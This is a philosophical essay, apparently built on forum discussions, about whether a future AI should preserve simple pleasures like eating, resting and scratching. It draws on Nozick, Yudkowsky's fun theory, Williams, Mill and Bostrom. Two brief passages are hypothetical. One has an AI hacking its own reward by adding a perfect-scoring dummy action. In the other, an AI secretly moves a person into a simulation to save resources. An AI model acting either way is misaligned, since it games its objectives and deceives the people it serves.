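Nozick's later argument about deception divides the list in the same way. He described a man who is proud of his art and happy in his family, although critics snicker at his work, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. The man is happy because he believes that his art is admired and his family loves him, and he wants both to be true. Laughter in company, talk among like-minded friends and the "rapture" of a safe environment depend on similar beliefs, because they would be hollow if the friends or the safety were fake. The taste of a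 steak does not depend on any belief about the steak. An essay from the John Templeton Foundation cites the film *The Matrix*, in which the character Cypher enjoys a steak that he knows does not exist. He still asks to have his memory wiped before he returns to the simulation for good, perhaps because a whole life there would also include pleasures that depend on belief.

Nozick accepted occasional visits to the machine. He thought they might teach people something, and that the machine's pleasures could be "quite acceptable in limited doses". On his view, a virtual dinner once a week would be harmless. He objected to a life spent entirely in the machine, and he still objected, though less strongly, when everyone shared the same illusion.

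Philosophers disagree about how much the thought experiment proves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* rejects the argument that reality must be good for people because most people value it. Most people also value wealth, but that doesn't mean anyone has to value it. A more modest argument is that the best explanation for why so many people care about reality is that it is valuable. This fails if something else better explains why people refuse the machine. In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, 84 percent of participants declined Nozick's original offer, but about a third of those who declined had ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. When Weijers asked instead about a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine and had enjoyed most of her best experiences there, 55 percent chose the machine for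 her. People's attachment to what they already have may explain part of the difference.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists use such results to deny that there is a widespread intuition against their view. But a person can value both pleasure and reality and still choose the machine when it offers enough pleasure, so choosing it doesn't show that they place no value on reality.

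One way to measure how much weight people give to reality is to hold pleasure equal, as virtual food is supposed to do. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, and more than 90 percent said that the stranger should choose the one in touch with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Another problem with any such comparison is that even someone nearly certain that only experience matters should choose the real life, since doing so gives up no pleasure and contact with reality might have some value. Ata's virtual food offered extra variety with no drawback, and an advantage of that size might be enough to win over most people who would prefer real food if the two were equally pleasant.

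Even if the argument succeeds against hedonists, it gives MrMind only limited support. Nozick held that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it. MrMind made no such claim about other people and was willing to let them live in simulations. His case rests on what he wants, as it would under a desire theory. Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions the common assumption that the machine is no problem for desire theories. One difficulty is that a desire theorist has to say the machine would be good for the minority who want to plug in, while most people judge that it would not. MrMind could accept this, since the reasoning that entitles him to real food also entitles muflax to the tank.

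### Old feelings with new triggers

Under one proposal in the thread, MrMind would stay in the real world, but different things would cause his feelings. He would get the pleasure of scratching from looking up a fact, the pleasure of sex from trading ideas with someone, and the pleasure of carving wood from steering a fleet of tiny robots. He would feel at home and safe in whatever surroundings he was in most often.

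He would keep all the old feelings and would not be deceived, since he would know that he was looking up a fact. But he would lose the link between each feeling and the activity that now produces it. MrMind objected to this loss, saying he would oppose anything that violated "the integrity of the present correlation between my brain states and the external world", and he counted his body's place between the two as part of that correlation.

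Taken literally, the demand is far too strong. A dentist's injection breaks the link between drilling and pain, and a child who learns to like olives changes the link between a taste and pleasure. MrMind presumably had no objection to either. It makes more sense to read him as refusing to have all the links redirected at once, so that he could no longer tell from his feelings what his body was doing.

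This matters in practice. The sense of safety is useful because it usually comes with actual safety, and a person who felt it in whatever place he visited most could settle down happily beside a cliff. Attaching the pleasure of scratching to a dictionary is much less dangerous. The proposal also left unclear whether scratching would remain pleasurable. If it did, MrMind would gain an enjoyable dictionary and lose only the exclusive connection between that feeling and his skin, so he would have less to object to.

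Nozick would probably have agreed with MrMind about the feeling of safety, because he thought people want their important emotions to fit the facts, but it is hard to say what facts the pleasure of scratching would have to fit.

A survey gives some idea of how other people weigh the fit between feelings and the situation. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared a short version of Nozick's scenario with two less artificial and less disruptive ones, which offered an "experience pill" and a pill that improved overall functioning. Only 29 percent accepted the machine, while 53 percent accepted the experience pill. The experience pill works somewhat as cocaine or amphetamines might, changing how good people feel but not how they perceive the world, so the choice is between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation.

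The increase of 24 percentage points suggests that many people care more about staying in the world than about having their feelings match it. But people are also used to pills and not to floating in a tank, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. A hedonist would expect nearly everyone to take the pill, yet 47 percent turned it down, though some of them may have been thinking of addiction. The pill also lifts a person's mood in every situation, while the change MrMind rejected would move one particular pleasure from the skin to a dictionary, so the result does not show that half the population would accept that change.

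### One unending pleasure

The forum called a mind reduced to nothing but maximal pleasure "orgasmium". MrMind warned that people who cared only about pleasure could not avoid becoming orgasmium. MixedNuts called this a false dichotomy, because people can also value choosing, planning, solving problems, helping others and having bittersweet or strange feelings. Someone could therefore give up scratching tomorrow and still have plenty of reasons to refuse orgasmium. Wedrifid made the same point, adding that orgasms were not even at the top of the list. They were right, because MrMind's argument leads to orgasmium only for someone who thinks that only the feeling matters.

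For a while at least, muflax thought that only the feeling mattered. MixedNuts tested this with a thought experiment in which muflax is permanently alone in the universe and has just completed a theory of everything. One button keeps resetting muflax's mind by thirty seconds, so the ecstasy of the discovery repeats for five minutes. The other plays five minutes of mildly amusing videos of cats in costume. Muflax chose the repeated ecstasy without hesitation. MixedNuts would probably choose the cats, and was more confident of rejecting the ecstasy for a small new insight, such as another proof of Pythagoras's theorem.

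Orgasmium preserves only an amount of pleasure. It has nothing that a desire theorist or Nozick would want to protect, and it lacks the variety that made MixedNuts willing to trade one pleasure for another. Even the pleasure is uncertain, because people can want something without enjoying it. *Are wireheads happy?* explains that wanting is easier for a brain to produce than enjoyment, because greater enjoyment requires several opioid sites to act together.

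### Is reward the only thing anyone values?

Muflax argued that people choose between actions by predicting how rewarding they will be. If something muflax wanted turned out to give no reward, muflax would conclude that the prediction had been wrong and try something else, rather than take the wanting as evidence of a deeper value. Muflax traced the enjoyment of various activities to only a handful of sources. Programming, for example, was fun because it triggered the pleasure of learning, and if reading a dictionary had triggered it equally well, muflax would have gone back to studying Latin. Evolution had tied each reward to particular activities, but muflax thought a person who found a short cut to the reward had no reason to avoid it.

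MixedNuts answered that nothing requires values to be about one's own experience, any more than it requires them to be about green things. MixedNuts would accept torture to stop someone from pressing a button that would destroy the world after both of them had died. MixedNuts also saw the appeal of self-imposed obstacles, and cited Orthodox Jewish vegans who find the dietary laws too easy and so declare some vegetables to be milk and others meat. When muflax dismissed the routes to reward as products of genes and culture, MixedNuts asked where muflax's own reasons had come from.

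The most damaging reply, which muflax conceded, was that someone who disowns every motive with an outside cause will have none left. Muflax had kept the pleasures that evolution produced but discarded the goal of reproduction. He admitted that the choice between caring only about experience and caring about the world looked arbitrary, and chose the first because it was simpler. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation of the facts to another, but it is much less clear why it should be a reason to want fewer things.

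Muflax then found a flaw in the case for wireheading without any help. An AI examining its own code might find one part that rates each possible action and another that picks the action with the highest rating. If the AI identified with the picking part, which responds only to the numbers, it would add a dummy action with a perfect score and choose that forever. Muflax saw that this would bypass the rating part, which contained the standards for judging what each action would bring about. Muflax withdrew the endorsement of wireheading "until I have a better understanding of the issue", but remained unsure how anyone could discover which standards a human brain really applies.

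Muflax's doubt did not last. In a later post, muflax listed the objections to wireheading and found none of them even remotely plausible. A commenter on that post gave an argument that the earlier retraction had lacked. The commenter described a machine that makes paper clips by predicting how many clips each possible action will produce, then taking the action with the highest prediction. One possible action is to overwrite the prediction with an enormous number. The machine scores this action poorly because its present model of the world predicts that overwriting the number will produce no paper clips.

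MrMind's refusals have the same structure. When he considers the offer of a dictionary that feels like scratching, he judges it by his current standards and rejects it because he would be reading instead of scratching. People are less consistent than the imaginary machine, and muflax was right that they tend to drop what stops rewarding them. Still, the comparison removes muflax's main reason for thinking that MrMind must be confused. It does not show that MrMind has described his own values correctly, which remains doubtful for the humblest items on his list. The commenter who had named the taste of good food as a terminal value saw no justification for refusing wireheading in that case. On that view, a convincing imitation of pleasure is real pleasure, which isn't true of knowledge or skill.

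### What a guarantee would have to cover

If only the feeling matters, a guarantee could be a list of sensations and a promise to supply them. The AI could use a tank, a pill or a wire, whichever was cheapest, and would only need to check that people enjoyed the result and did not merely crave it. Muflax would not object, but MrMind would find the guarantee nearly worthless because it would permit every substitution he rejected.

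If a feeling has to come with its usual cause, the guarantee must protect the link between them. The pleasure of eating would have to come from food that relieved hunger or at least had a flavor, and the pleasure of rest from lying down tired. This forbids the rearranged triggers and feeding signals to a brain whose body is nourished some other way. It would still allow a life inside a simulation, as long as the simulated body got hungry and tired, and simulated meals and beds relieved its hunger and tiredness. MixedNuts, who wanted to move into an elaborate simulation with real people in it, could accept such a guarantee.

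MrMind asked for the physical activity, which is the promise that takes the most resources to keep. It needs living bodies, actual food, wood to carve and room to run. When muflax called wanting the causes along with the fun "awfully inefficient", MrMind replied that this attitude was exactly why he had written his request.

For MrMind, a guarantee of physical activity would also have to include a right not to be deceived about which world he is in. Guarantees that take fewer resources can leave this out, because people can tell for themselves whether they are enjoying a meal. But MrMind admits that they could not tell a real meal from a perfect simulation of one, and Nozick's machine makes its users forget that they plugged in. To save resources, an AI could move MrMind into a simulation overnight, and he would go on eating breakfast without objecting.

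## Is a life of simple, repeated pleasures worse than one of growing challenge?

Even if an AI kept every item on MrMind's list as he wanted it, with real food and real tiredness, the life he asked for might be a poor one. A person could eat, rest and scratch for ten thousand years, enjoy all of it, and still miss most of what such a long life could contain.

Yudkowsky's fun theory tends to support that verdict. He condensed the theory into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for imagining a future people might want to live in. Three of the laws count against simple pleasures. Life should contain novelty, preferably of a kind that teaches people something. It should replace drudgery with high-quality challenge, because making a game easier does not always make it better. And each person's life should keep improving. Scratching meets none of these conditions, and lying down when tired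 changes little between childhood and old age. Eating does somewhat better, since a cook can invent dishes and become more skilled.

### Why novelty, and why improvement?

The law of novelty rests on a claim about learning. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a problem is fun when it is neither trivial nor impossible for the person solving it, and that solving one problem uses up some of the fun in others like it. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time can learn general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube may still be hard, but they learn less from it. People who become cleverer exhaust a given set of problems sooner, but they can also take on problems that used to be too hard for them. Yudkowsky thought this gain far outweighed the loss, so someone who kept growing would be unlikely to run out of fun.

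This explains why a growing mind needs new problems, but not why people should stop enjoying things they can no longer learn from. One commenter asked Yudkowsky to respect "the sheer human pleasure of doing things" without demanding an educational justification for each of them. Another could not see why solving another irrelevant mathematical problem was better than turning yet another table leg. That objection would be stronger in a utopia than it is now, because if a powerful AI had already solved the problems that mattered, most challenges left for people would be artificial.

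The law of improvement is a response to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to get used to good fortune until it no longer makes them happier. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky asked whether a life could improve fast enough to stay ahead of this tendency. He calculated, half-jokingly, what would happen if the best orgasm of a person's life got 10 percent better every year. On his rough assumptions, the brain chemicals involved would collapse into a black hole in less than 1,200 years, once the pleasure had grown by a factor of about 10⁴⁷. A redesigned brain that stored pleasure as an ordinary 64-bit number could go up to about 10³⁰⁸, but it would still reach that limit in just under 7,500 years.

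An endlessly improving life therefore can't consist of ever more intense pleasure, whether the pleasure comes from discovery or from dinner. If the law can be obeyed at all, people have to improve in some other way, such as by understanding more or being able to do more. Simple pleasures offer little room for that, but people can improve in these ways while still enjoying the same dinners.

Yudkowsky mentioned the finding that lottery winners are not much happier than other people. The 1978 study behind it, by Philip Brickman and colleagues, also found that winners reported less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary events such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The study had only 22 winners, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a great improvement can spoil small pleasures. In *Natural wireheadings*, muflax reported a similar loss, in that better fiction had ruined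 the trash muflax enjoyed in childhood. Muflax was deliberately not learning to cook, to keep enjoying cheap and simple food.

### Potato chips and table legs

Yudkowsky's best-known example of bad repetition comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character named Peer lives as software and has a program that changes his interests at random. He has studied the brain for sixty-seven years, written over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. Now he makes table legs, and his warehouse holds 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky found the scene "utterly horrifying". He could imagine carving one table leg if it taught him something, but Peer learned nothing new from the 162,329th.

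In *Sensual Experience* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that some people have probably eaten 162,329 potato chips, which involves even less novelty and challenge than carving the same number of table legs. Eating that many would take about nine chips a day for fifty years. He also complained that the sense of taste had become worse than useless as a guide to what to eat, because manufacturers design food to exploit it. A good future could easily fix this problem by making chips harmless or by having nobody profit from overeating, but eating them would still be repetitive.

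A commenter objected that eating a chip takes much less time and mental energy than carving a table leg. If a leg takes an hour, Peer has carved eight hours a day, every day, for more than fifty-five years, which has displaced nearly everything else in his life. If a chip takes ten seconds, eating all 162,329 takes less than nineteen days, and the eater can read about group theory at the same time, so the chips displace almost nothing. Counting repetitions makes the two lives look alike because it leaves out this difference.

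Peer's table legs are also absurd because people carve table legs to make tables, and nobody will ever use his. A chip, by contrast, has fully served its purpose once somebody enjoys it. And Peer's fascination came from a program that rewrote his interests, whereas people who like chips have not dulled their minds in order to like them.

The example does count against spending most of a very long life on one repeated pleasure. But MrMind asked for these pleasures to remain available at any point in his future, and he could have that while spending an hour a day on them.

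### What Yudkowsky said in favor of the senses

MrMind could have quoted a good deal from Yudkowsky's own texts. One of the *31 Laws of Fun* is that everyday life should fully use the senses and the body as well as the brain. *Sensual Experience* is mostly a complaint that modern work fails to do this. Yudkowsky loved programming and thought there was no limit to the talent it could use, but he wrote that when he solved a problem there was "no wind on my face". He wanted future people to have more senses, and new brain areas to go with them, so that abstract work could feel as vivid as running.

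He also wrote that there was "a lot to be said for grandfathering in the senses we started with", meaning keeping them because we already have them. He gave two reasons for keeping taste. First, keeping the old senses preserves people's memories of their lives, presumably because someone who could no longer taste anything would struggle to make sense of a remembered birthday cake. Second, he thought a mind that edited itself could easily collapse into a bare pleasure center, so people should be wary of anything that simplified what they cared about.

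The second reason supports MrMind's view by appealing to the forum's love of complexity. Removing the enjoyment of food makes a person simpler, even if each meal is simple. The first reason is narrower, since it doesn't support giving a sense of taste to people who have never had one. Yudkowsky also wanted people to question the senses they had and not assume they would always keep them. He thought it odd, for example, that taste buds send the brain a more complicated signal than the sex organs do. MixedNuts, who wanted complex fun, spent part of a day comparing the taste, texture and temperature of a peach and a pastry, which shows how much the signal from food can contain.

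Yudkowsky came closest to an exemption for bodily routine in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He argued that people should not get bored with very low-level repetition, such as breathing, or with very high-level constants, such as thinking, but should seek novelty at the levels in between. An activity counts as low-level only if people cannot avoid repeating it and need it for more interesting activities. Eating and sleeping meet both conditions today but would meet neither in a utopia where bodies didn't need them, so the exemption would stop applying just when MrMind needed it. But the reason for the exemption is that a repeated activity can be harmless when the interesting part of life happens elsewhere, and this would still be true of meals that people didn't need.

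Yudkowsky also wrote that listing these laws did not deny the ones he had left out. He gave humor as an example, since a world without laughter would be a sad one. Laughter is also on MrMind's list, so MrMind's charge that the theory was "dangerously narrow" is a fair description of its emphasis, but less so of what Yudkowsky would have allowed.

### Having enough

MrMind proposed amending fun theory to allow for people who reach a certain level of happiness, "need no more", and can stay there contentedly forever. If even one such person exists, a good life does not always require continuous improvement. MrMind did not claim that everyone should prefer a simple life. But the pursuit of more and more fun struck him as meaningless and "childish", a word he was not satisfied with. Nobody has tested contentment over a thousand years, so neither his claim nor the prediction that he would become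 dissatisfied is conclusive.

Around 300 BC, Epicurus made the stronger claim in his *Principal Doctrines* that bodily pleasure stops increasing once the pain of want is gone, and after that only varies. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he wrote that bread and water give the greatest pleasure to a person who needs them. He even held that infinite time contains no more pleasure than finite time for anyone who understands this limit. On this view, the law of improvement rests on a mistake about pleasure, because pleasure cannot increase beyond the limit.

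MrMind could appeal to Epicurus, but only awkwardly. Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its maximum when want ends, which would mean that a person who never gets hungry is already at the maximum and dinner can offer him only variety. The Cyrenaics, a rival school, objected that being free of pain is no more pleasant than being asleep, which resembles Callicles's complaint about living like a stone. Cabanac's distinction between pleasure and near-indifferent comfort gives the Cyrenaics some support. MrMind's position doesn't depend on any of these arguments, because he can admit that greater pleasures exist and say only that he doesn't want them.

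The philosopher Michael Slote defended that attitude in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). He described an office worker who has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. The worker would enjoy a free snack from the refrigerator beside the desk but does not take one. Slote thought this could be perfectly reasonable simply because the worker was fine without it, even if the worker was not dieting or too busy. Most people recognize the case, though a critic can always suspect a hidden drawback, such as the trouble of reaching for the door. A hedonist has to say that the worker missed a small benefit, but a desire theorist can deny this.

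If people differ in how much they want, then general laws of fun will suit some better than others. Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, reviewed Yudkowsky's laws with this in mind. She saw no reason why life should keep getting better. If a state was wonderful, she thought people should take "a flying leap there and carry on forever", and if they grew tired of it, then it had not stayed wonderful. Yudkowsky might have answered that human beings get used to things, so no such state exists for them. But this is a fact about present brains and gives no independent reason to value improvement.

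She also objected to being given challenges she had not chosen. Yudkowsky had praised hunter-gatherers who whittled their own flutes, and Alicorn asked what would happen if she wanted to play the flute now but was not due to whittle one until her seventeenth century in utopia. She thought it was perfectly good to get a flute from a specialist or as a gift. She planned to try making butter one day, but was glad she did not have to make it every time she wanted scrambled eggs. If an AI withheld something because its designers believed in a law of fun, people would know that somebody had decided they could not have it. She thought a utopia that disappointed its inhabitants in this way would be terribly sad.

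Robert Miles pointed out that Alicorn had misread the law about the senses as a plan to send people back to the savanna. Yudkowsky had written only that the world should be more like the savanna than like a windowless office. Vladimir Nesov replied that the laws were never meant for an AI to enforce, and that one lesson of the essays was that nobody should try to write such rules by hand. This answers the fear that Yudkowsky wanted to impose his list. It does not answer Alicorn's point about variety, because advice that assumes everyone wants growing challenge will be bad advice for people who do not.

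A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* noticed the same variety in how people play games. Some are happy to play Mario Kart thousands of times, while others always need the latest Final Fantasy. The commenter added that increasingly complex fun would probably use more energy, and suggested giving each group half of the available resources. The Mario Kart players could then make their half last much longer, so being easily satisfied is an advantage if a long life is worth having.

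### Would simple pleasures last forever?

Staying satisfied with simple pleasures may be harder over an endless life than over eighty years, and MrMind wanted his for as long as he existed. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that any endless human life would become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir and been forty-two years old for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, and singing and silence are the same. She refuses another dose and dies.

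In Williams's dilemma, a person whose character stays fixed will eventually be bored, because everything that could happen to someone of that character and mean anything to them will already have happened. If their character keeps changing, they may never be bored, but it is doubtful that they have any reason now to look forward to such a remote and different life. MrMind, who wanted to stay much as he was, seems likely to end up bored.

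John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that Williams had overlooked the difference between pleasures that exhaust themselves and pleasures that can be repeated. A person who climbs a mountain to prove that they can overcome a fear of heights has no reason to prove it again. But people who have just enjoyed a fine meal, sex or a favorite piece of music will want it again after a while, and will enjoy it as much as before. Fischer thought that an endless life could remain attractive if it contained a varied mixture of repeatable pleasures, and that ordinary lives are worth living despite some boring stretches.

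Need-based pleasures pass Fischer's test unusually well, because the need restores the pleasure. Hunger makes dinner attractive again within hours, a day's exertion does the same for lying down, and an itch may make scratching pleasant again within minutes. In a very long life, it is therefore an advantage that these pleasures depend on a lack, which is what made Plato suspicious of them. Removing bodily needs altogether would also remove this advantage. People could still enjoy eating without hunger, for the taste and company, but keeping it fresh would depend more on variety and the passage of time. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* thought these could be enough, because interest in strawberries grows back if a person eats them only every six months.

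The test leaves open what happens over much longer periods. A person who dines every evening for ten thousand years eats more than three and a half million dinners, and might tire of them even if their appetite returns each day. Whether they do may depend on memory. One reader of *Continuous Improvement* expected to be satisfied with ups and downs that never grew larger, because his memory was so bad. If people still forget most of their meals, dinners from centuries ago can't make tonight's much less enjoyable, but someone redesigned to remember every mouthful might be worse off.

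Williams could also have replied using his own distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive, such as the desire not to be hungry tomorrow if one is still living then. Others, which he called categorical desires, give people a reason to be alive at all, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. Elina Makropulos could presumably still taste her food, but she had nothing to go on living for. The desires for food, rest and relief from itching seem mostly conditional, although someone might well want to live until the next peach season. So repeatable pleasures can prevent a great deal of tedium, but most people would probably need something else to give them a reason to go on living.

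### Haydn and the oyster

A critic of the simple life can also argue, without appealing to boredom, that some pleasures are better than others however long they last. John Stuart Mill, a hedonist, made this argument in *Utilitarianism* (1861) in reply to the charge that hedonism was a philosophy fit for pigs. He held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To find out which of two pleasures is higher, Mill proposed asking people who have experienced both. If nearly all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is of higher quality. Mill believed that such judges favored pleasures that use the mind, and concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied".

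His test is hard to apply to MrMind's choice because nobody has yet experienced the grander pleasures that ata expected. It can also give contradictory results. Hardly any musician would give up music for any quantity of good dinners, but many would also refuse to give up all taste, rest and sex forever for any quantity of additional music. If refusing such a trade proves that a pleasure is higher, each kind is higher than the other. The refusals more likely show that people who know both kinds want some of each.

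Roger Crisp sharpened Mill's comparison in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). He imagines a soul in heaven choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, with its success, friends and music, and the life of an oyster. The oyster feels only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. When the soul picks Haydn, an angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes, but Haydn's life would end at seventy-seven. Most people still choose Haydn. But if only the amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be better.

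Crisp, who later defended hedonism himself, suggested that a hedonist might agree with the majority, because Haydn's life may be so enjoyable that no length of mild floating could be as enjoyable overall. That avoids the unwelcome conclusion, but it implies something hard to believe. In a long series of lives leading from the oyster's to Haydn's, each only slightly more enjoyable per hour than the one before, some tiny improvement would have to outweigh any amount of additional time.

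A hedonist does better to accept that a long enough oyster's life is better than Haydn's, and to explain why people reject that conclusion. When people imagine millions of years in a warm bath, they imagine getting bored, but the oyster has no memory of yesterday and is never bored. People are also bad at grasping large numbers, so a million years of pleasure and a billion feel much the same to them. These explanations weaken the example considerably but probably don't defeat it, since many people would still choose Haydn's life after correcting for both mistakes, because the oyster never understands, makes or loves anything.

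The life MrMind's list describes is very different from the oyster's. The list includes conversation, laughter, music, dancing and carving wood, none of which an oyster is capable of, and Haydn enjoyed at least some of them.

### When there is nothing left to solve

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future in which this comparison would matter in practice. He calls this future "post-instrumental" because machines do everything useful better than people, so nobody's effort serves a practical purpose. Human nature is also fully malleable. Bostrom proposes five layers of what could still make life good. The first is pleasure, and the second is richness of experience, which means enjoying things such as beauty and understanding rather than feeling pleasure alone. The other three are activities people do for their own sake, artificial purposes they set themselves,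 and purposes that arise from their ties to other people and to traditions.

Pleasure comes first because it is the easiest of these goods to secure. *Book Review*, a post about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that pleasure limits how badly things could go. If people in such a world could think of nothing else to do, they could at least live in perfect bliss. This doesn't yet give MrMind what he wanted, because an AI could supply bliss without any food. But Bostrom also discusses everyday pleasures such as tea. He grants that a few decades of study might permanently exhaust what a reader finds interesting in Shakespeare, but suggests that the "162,330th cup of tea", drunk on a two-hundredth birthday, may be as valuable as one drunk a century earlier.

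Bostrom was evidently answering Yudkowsky, since the number of cups is one more than the number of Peer's table legs. It comes to a little over two cups a day, which is a moderate habit. Bostrom argues that being interesting and being enjoyable are separate kinds of value, and that only the first depends on novelty. Elsewhere he compares a life that has stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps producing new patterns. A person's days could likewise follow the same outline for centuries while every conversation is different.

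In a world like this, challenge may be harder to preserve than the pleasure of drinking tea, which people can still enjoy when they know exactly how good the next cup will taste. Bostrom expects people to turn to sports and games, but his reviewer doubts that these would stay exciting. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell each weightlifter exactly how much they would be able to lift after a year, and there would be little contest left once everyone knew the result. Team games would be harder to predict, and people might agree not to use the computer, but they would need to protect the challenge deliberately.

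### Not enough, or no use at all?

Peer's workshop, Elina Makropulos and the oyster all support the conclusion that simple pleasures are not enough for a good life, because each describes a life in which almost everything else is missing. Critics can easily but mistakenly draw a much stronger conclusion, that simple pleasures add nothing to a good life. None of the three examples supports this. Testing it requires removing the simple pleasures from a life while keeping everything else the same.

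Suppose the angel offered two versions of Haydn's life, with the same music, friends and success. In one he enjoys his dinners and sleeps well. In the other all food tastes like cardboard and lying down brings no relief. Nearly everyone would choose the first. Even someone who agreed with Mill that no quantity of dinners could make up for losing the music would have a reason to prefer it, since the music is the same in both. Only someone who thinks bodily pleasure has no value could be indifferent, and neither Mill nor Yudkowsky thought that.

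In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus to imagine a life full of pleasure but without memory, knowledge or thought, and says it would be the life of a shellfish. He then asks about a life of complete understanding without pleasure or pain. Protarchus would choose neither, and they agree that a mixture is better than both. They include pure pleasures, necessary pleasures and those that accompany health and moderation, but exclude the most violent ones.

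A good life would presumably include eating and resting. Plato might have excluded a lifetime of scratching, but scratching an occasional itch does not prevent anyone from doing other things. The drawback of simple pleasures is that they take time and attention from other things, and most of the pleasures on MrMind's list take little of either. The drawback would become large only if he did little else, or if contentment with small things kept him from ever trying anything he would have valued more.

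## Is the wish to keep present pleasures a bias or a reason?

A man who has only known dinners, naps and itches may be content with them simply because he is used to them. Muflax raised this possibility in *natural wireheadings formal request*, asking why anyone would choose "the uncool option" and whether MrMind might have "some kind of status-quo bias", a preference for something because it is what one already has. MrMind did not answer directly, and a person could give his reply with or without the bias. He thought it too strong to say that he would never choose the grander existence, but as far as he understood his present preferences, it did not tempt him at all.

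Muflax had also looked for a different source of error, in how people picture the future. Muflax's mother had once objected to a future in which people spent most of their leisure in virtual worlds, saying that she valued gardening and similar menial tasks. Questioning showed that she actually disliked the look of it, because she associated machines with a sterile place where people lay hooked up to computers like heroin addicts. A better description might have changed her mind. MrMind replied that he liked robots and AI and wanted more of them, but placed no value on complexity for its own sake. If he was right about that, the imagery was not what put him off, and attachment to the familiar remains the main candidate for a bias.

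The same suspicion came up under Alicorn's post about the laws of fun. When she complained about having to earn her flute, the commenter Zvi said this sounded mostly like loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. She was comparing the proposed utopia with what she could already do. Alicorn had also compared modern food with the insects she dreaded having to eat. Another commenter, AdeleneDawner, suggested comparing it instead with the "super-perfect food" of the far future. People raised on that food might find plants grown in dirt as disgusting as Alicorn found insects, and they would hardly ask for present-day food back.

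### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a more systematic way to detect this bias. Part of their evidence that it is common is a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability, including the one it already had. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable, more expensive service.

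Their test applies to a quantity that could go up or down, such as intelligence. Suppose someone thinks that raising it would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too. They are then claiming that the present amount is better than any amount slightly above or below it. For most quantities, few amounts meet that condition, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present amount did. The person therefore needs to explain why it does, and without a good explanation there is reason to suspect bias.

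Hunger is a quantity of this kind. MrMind did not want to lose his hunger, and he presumably would not want to be ravenous every hour either, so he seems committed to the view that human appetite is about right as it is. Bostrom and Ord discuss four explanations someone in his position might offer.

He could defend the present setting by appealing to evolution, the disruption of changing it, or risk. Appetite is close to the worst case for the argument that evolution has already found the best setting, though that argument works for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord use the sweet tooth as an example of a trait that helped when calories were scarce and does harm when a chocolate bar is always within reach. Changing appetite would be disruptive, since kitchens, holidays and friendships are all built around meals, but people would go through the disruption once and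 benefit permanently. Someone who expects to live for thousands of years has more time than anyone for the benefits to make up for it. Risk favors the present only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains, since an uncertain change may also turn out better than expected.

The fourth explanation fits MrMind best, because he said his concern was partly about identity. A radical enough change might replace a person with somebody else, which could be bad for the original person. Bostrom and Ord answer that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them. The comparison works well for simple pleasures, since most adults have lost the delight they once took in being swung around by the arms, and few mourn it. But children grow up gradually and keep their enjoyment of food, so the comparison does not show that someone could lose all of that enjoyment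 at once without being worse off.

The test is less able to detect bias in MrMind's actual request than in his appetite. Gaining or losing an entire kind of pleasure is a large change, and Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. If the test is applied to the number of pleasures open to him, MrMind resembles the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits. Bostrom and Ord think Sandel may pass the test because he seems to believe that parents should have less control than they do now. Similarly, MrMind objected to a shorter list of pleasures but not to a longer one, and ended his own list with "More will come!"

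The test has more force against MrMind's contentment with his present level of happiness, since he would surely not have welcomed less. But he claimed only that he had enough, and someone who has enough need not think he has the best possible amount. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they missed a way to meet its burden of proof.

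### Would anyone choose to start being hungry?

Imagine a woman who has never been hungry because her body has always nourished itself. She likes the taste of food well enough. Somebody offers her hunger, which would make her uncomfortable several times a day until she ate, but would also make dinner taste much better. She might well say no, because she can easily imagine the discomfort but struggles to imagine the improvement, having no memory of a meal that hunger made delicious.

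If she refuses hunger and MrMind refuses to give it up, they closely resemble the two groups of electricity customers. The symmetry suggests that at least one of them is favoring what they are used to, but it does not show which, and the biased refusal may be hers. People who had lived for years both with and without hunger would be much better judges, but there are hardly any.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, avoids part of this problem. In their story, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start. Nobody would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this. But then it would also have been good to take the therapy if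 there had never been any poison.

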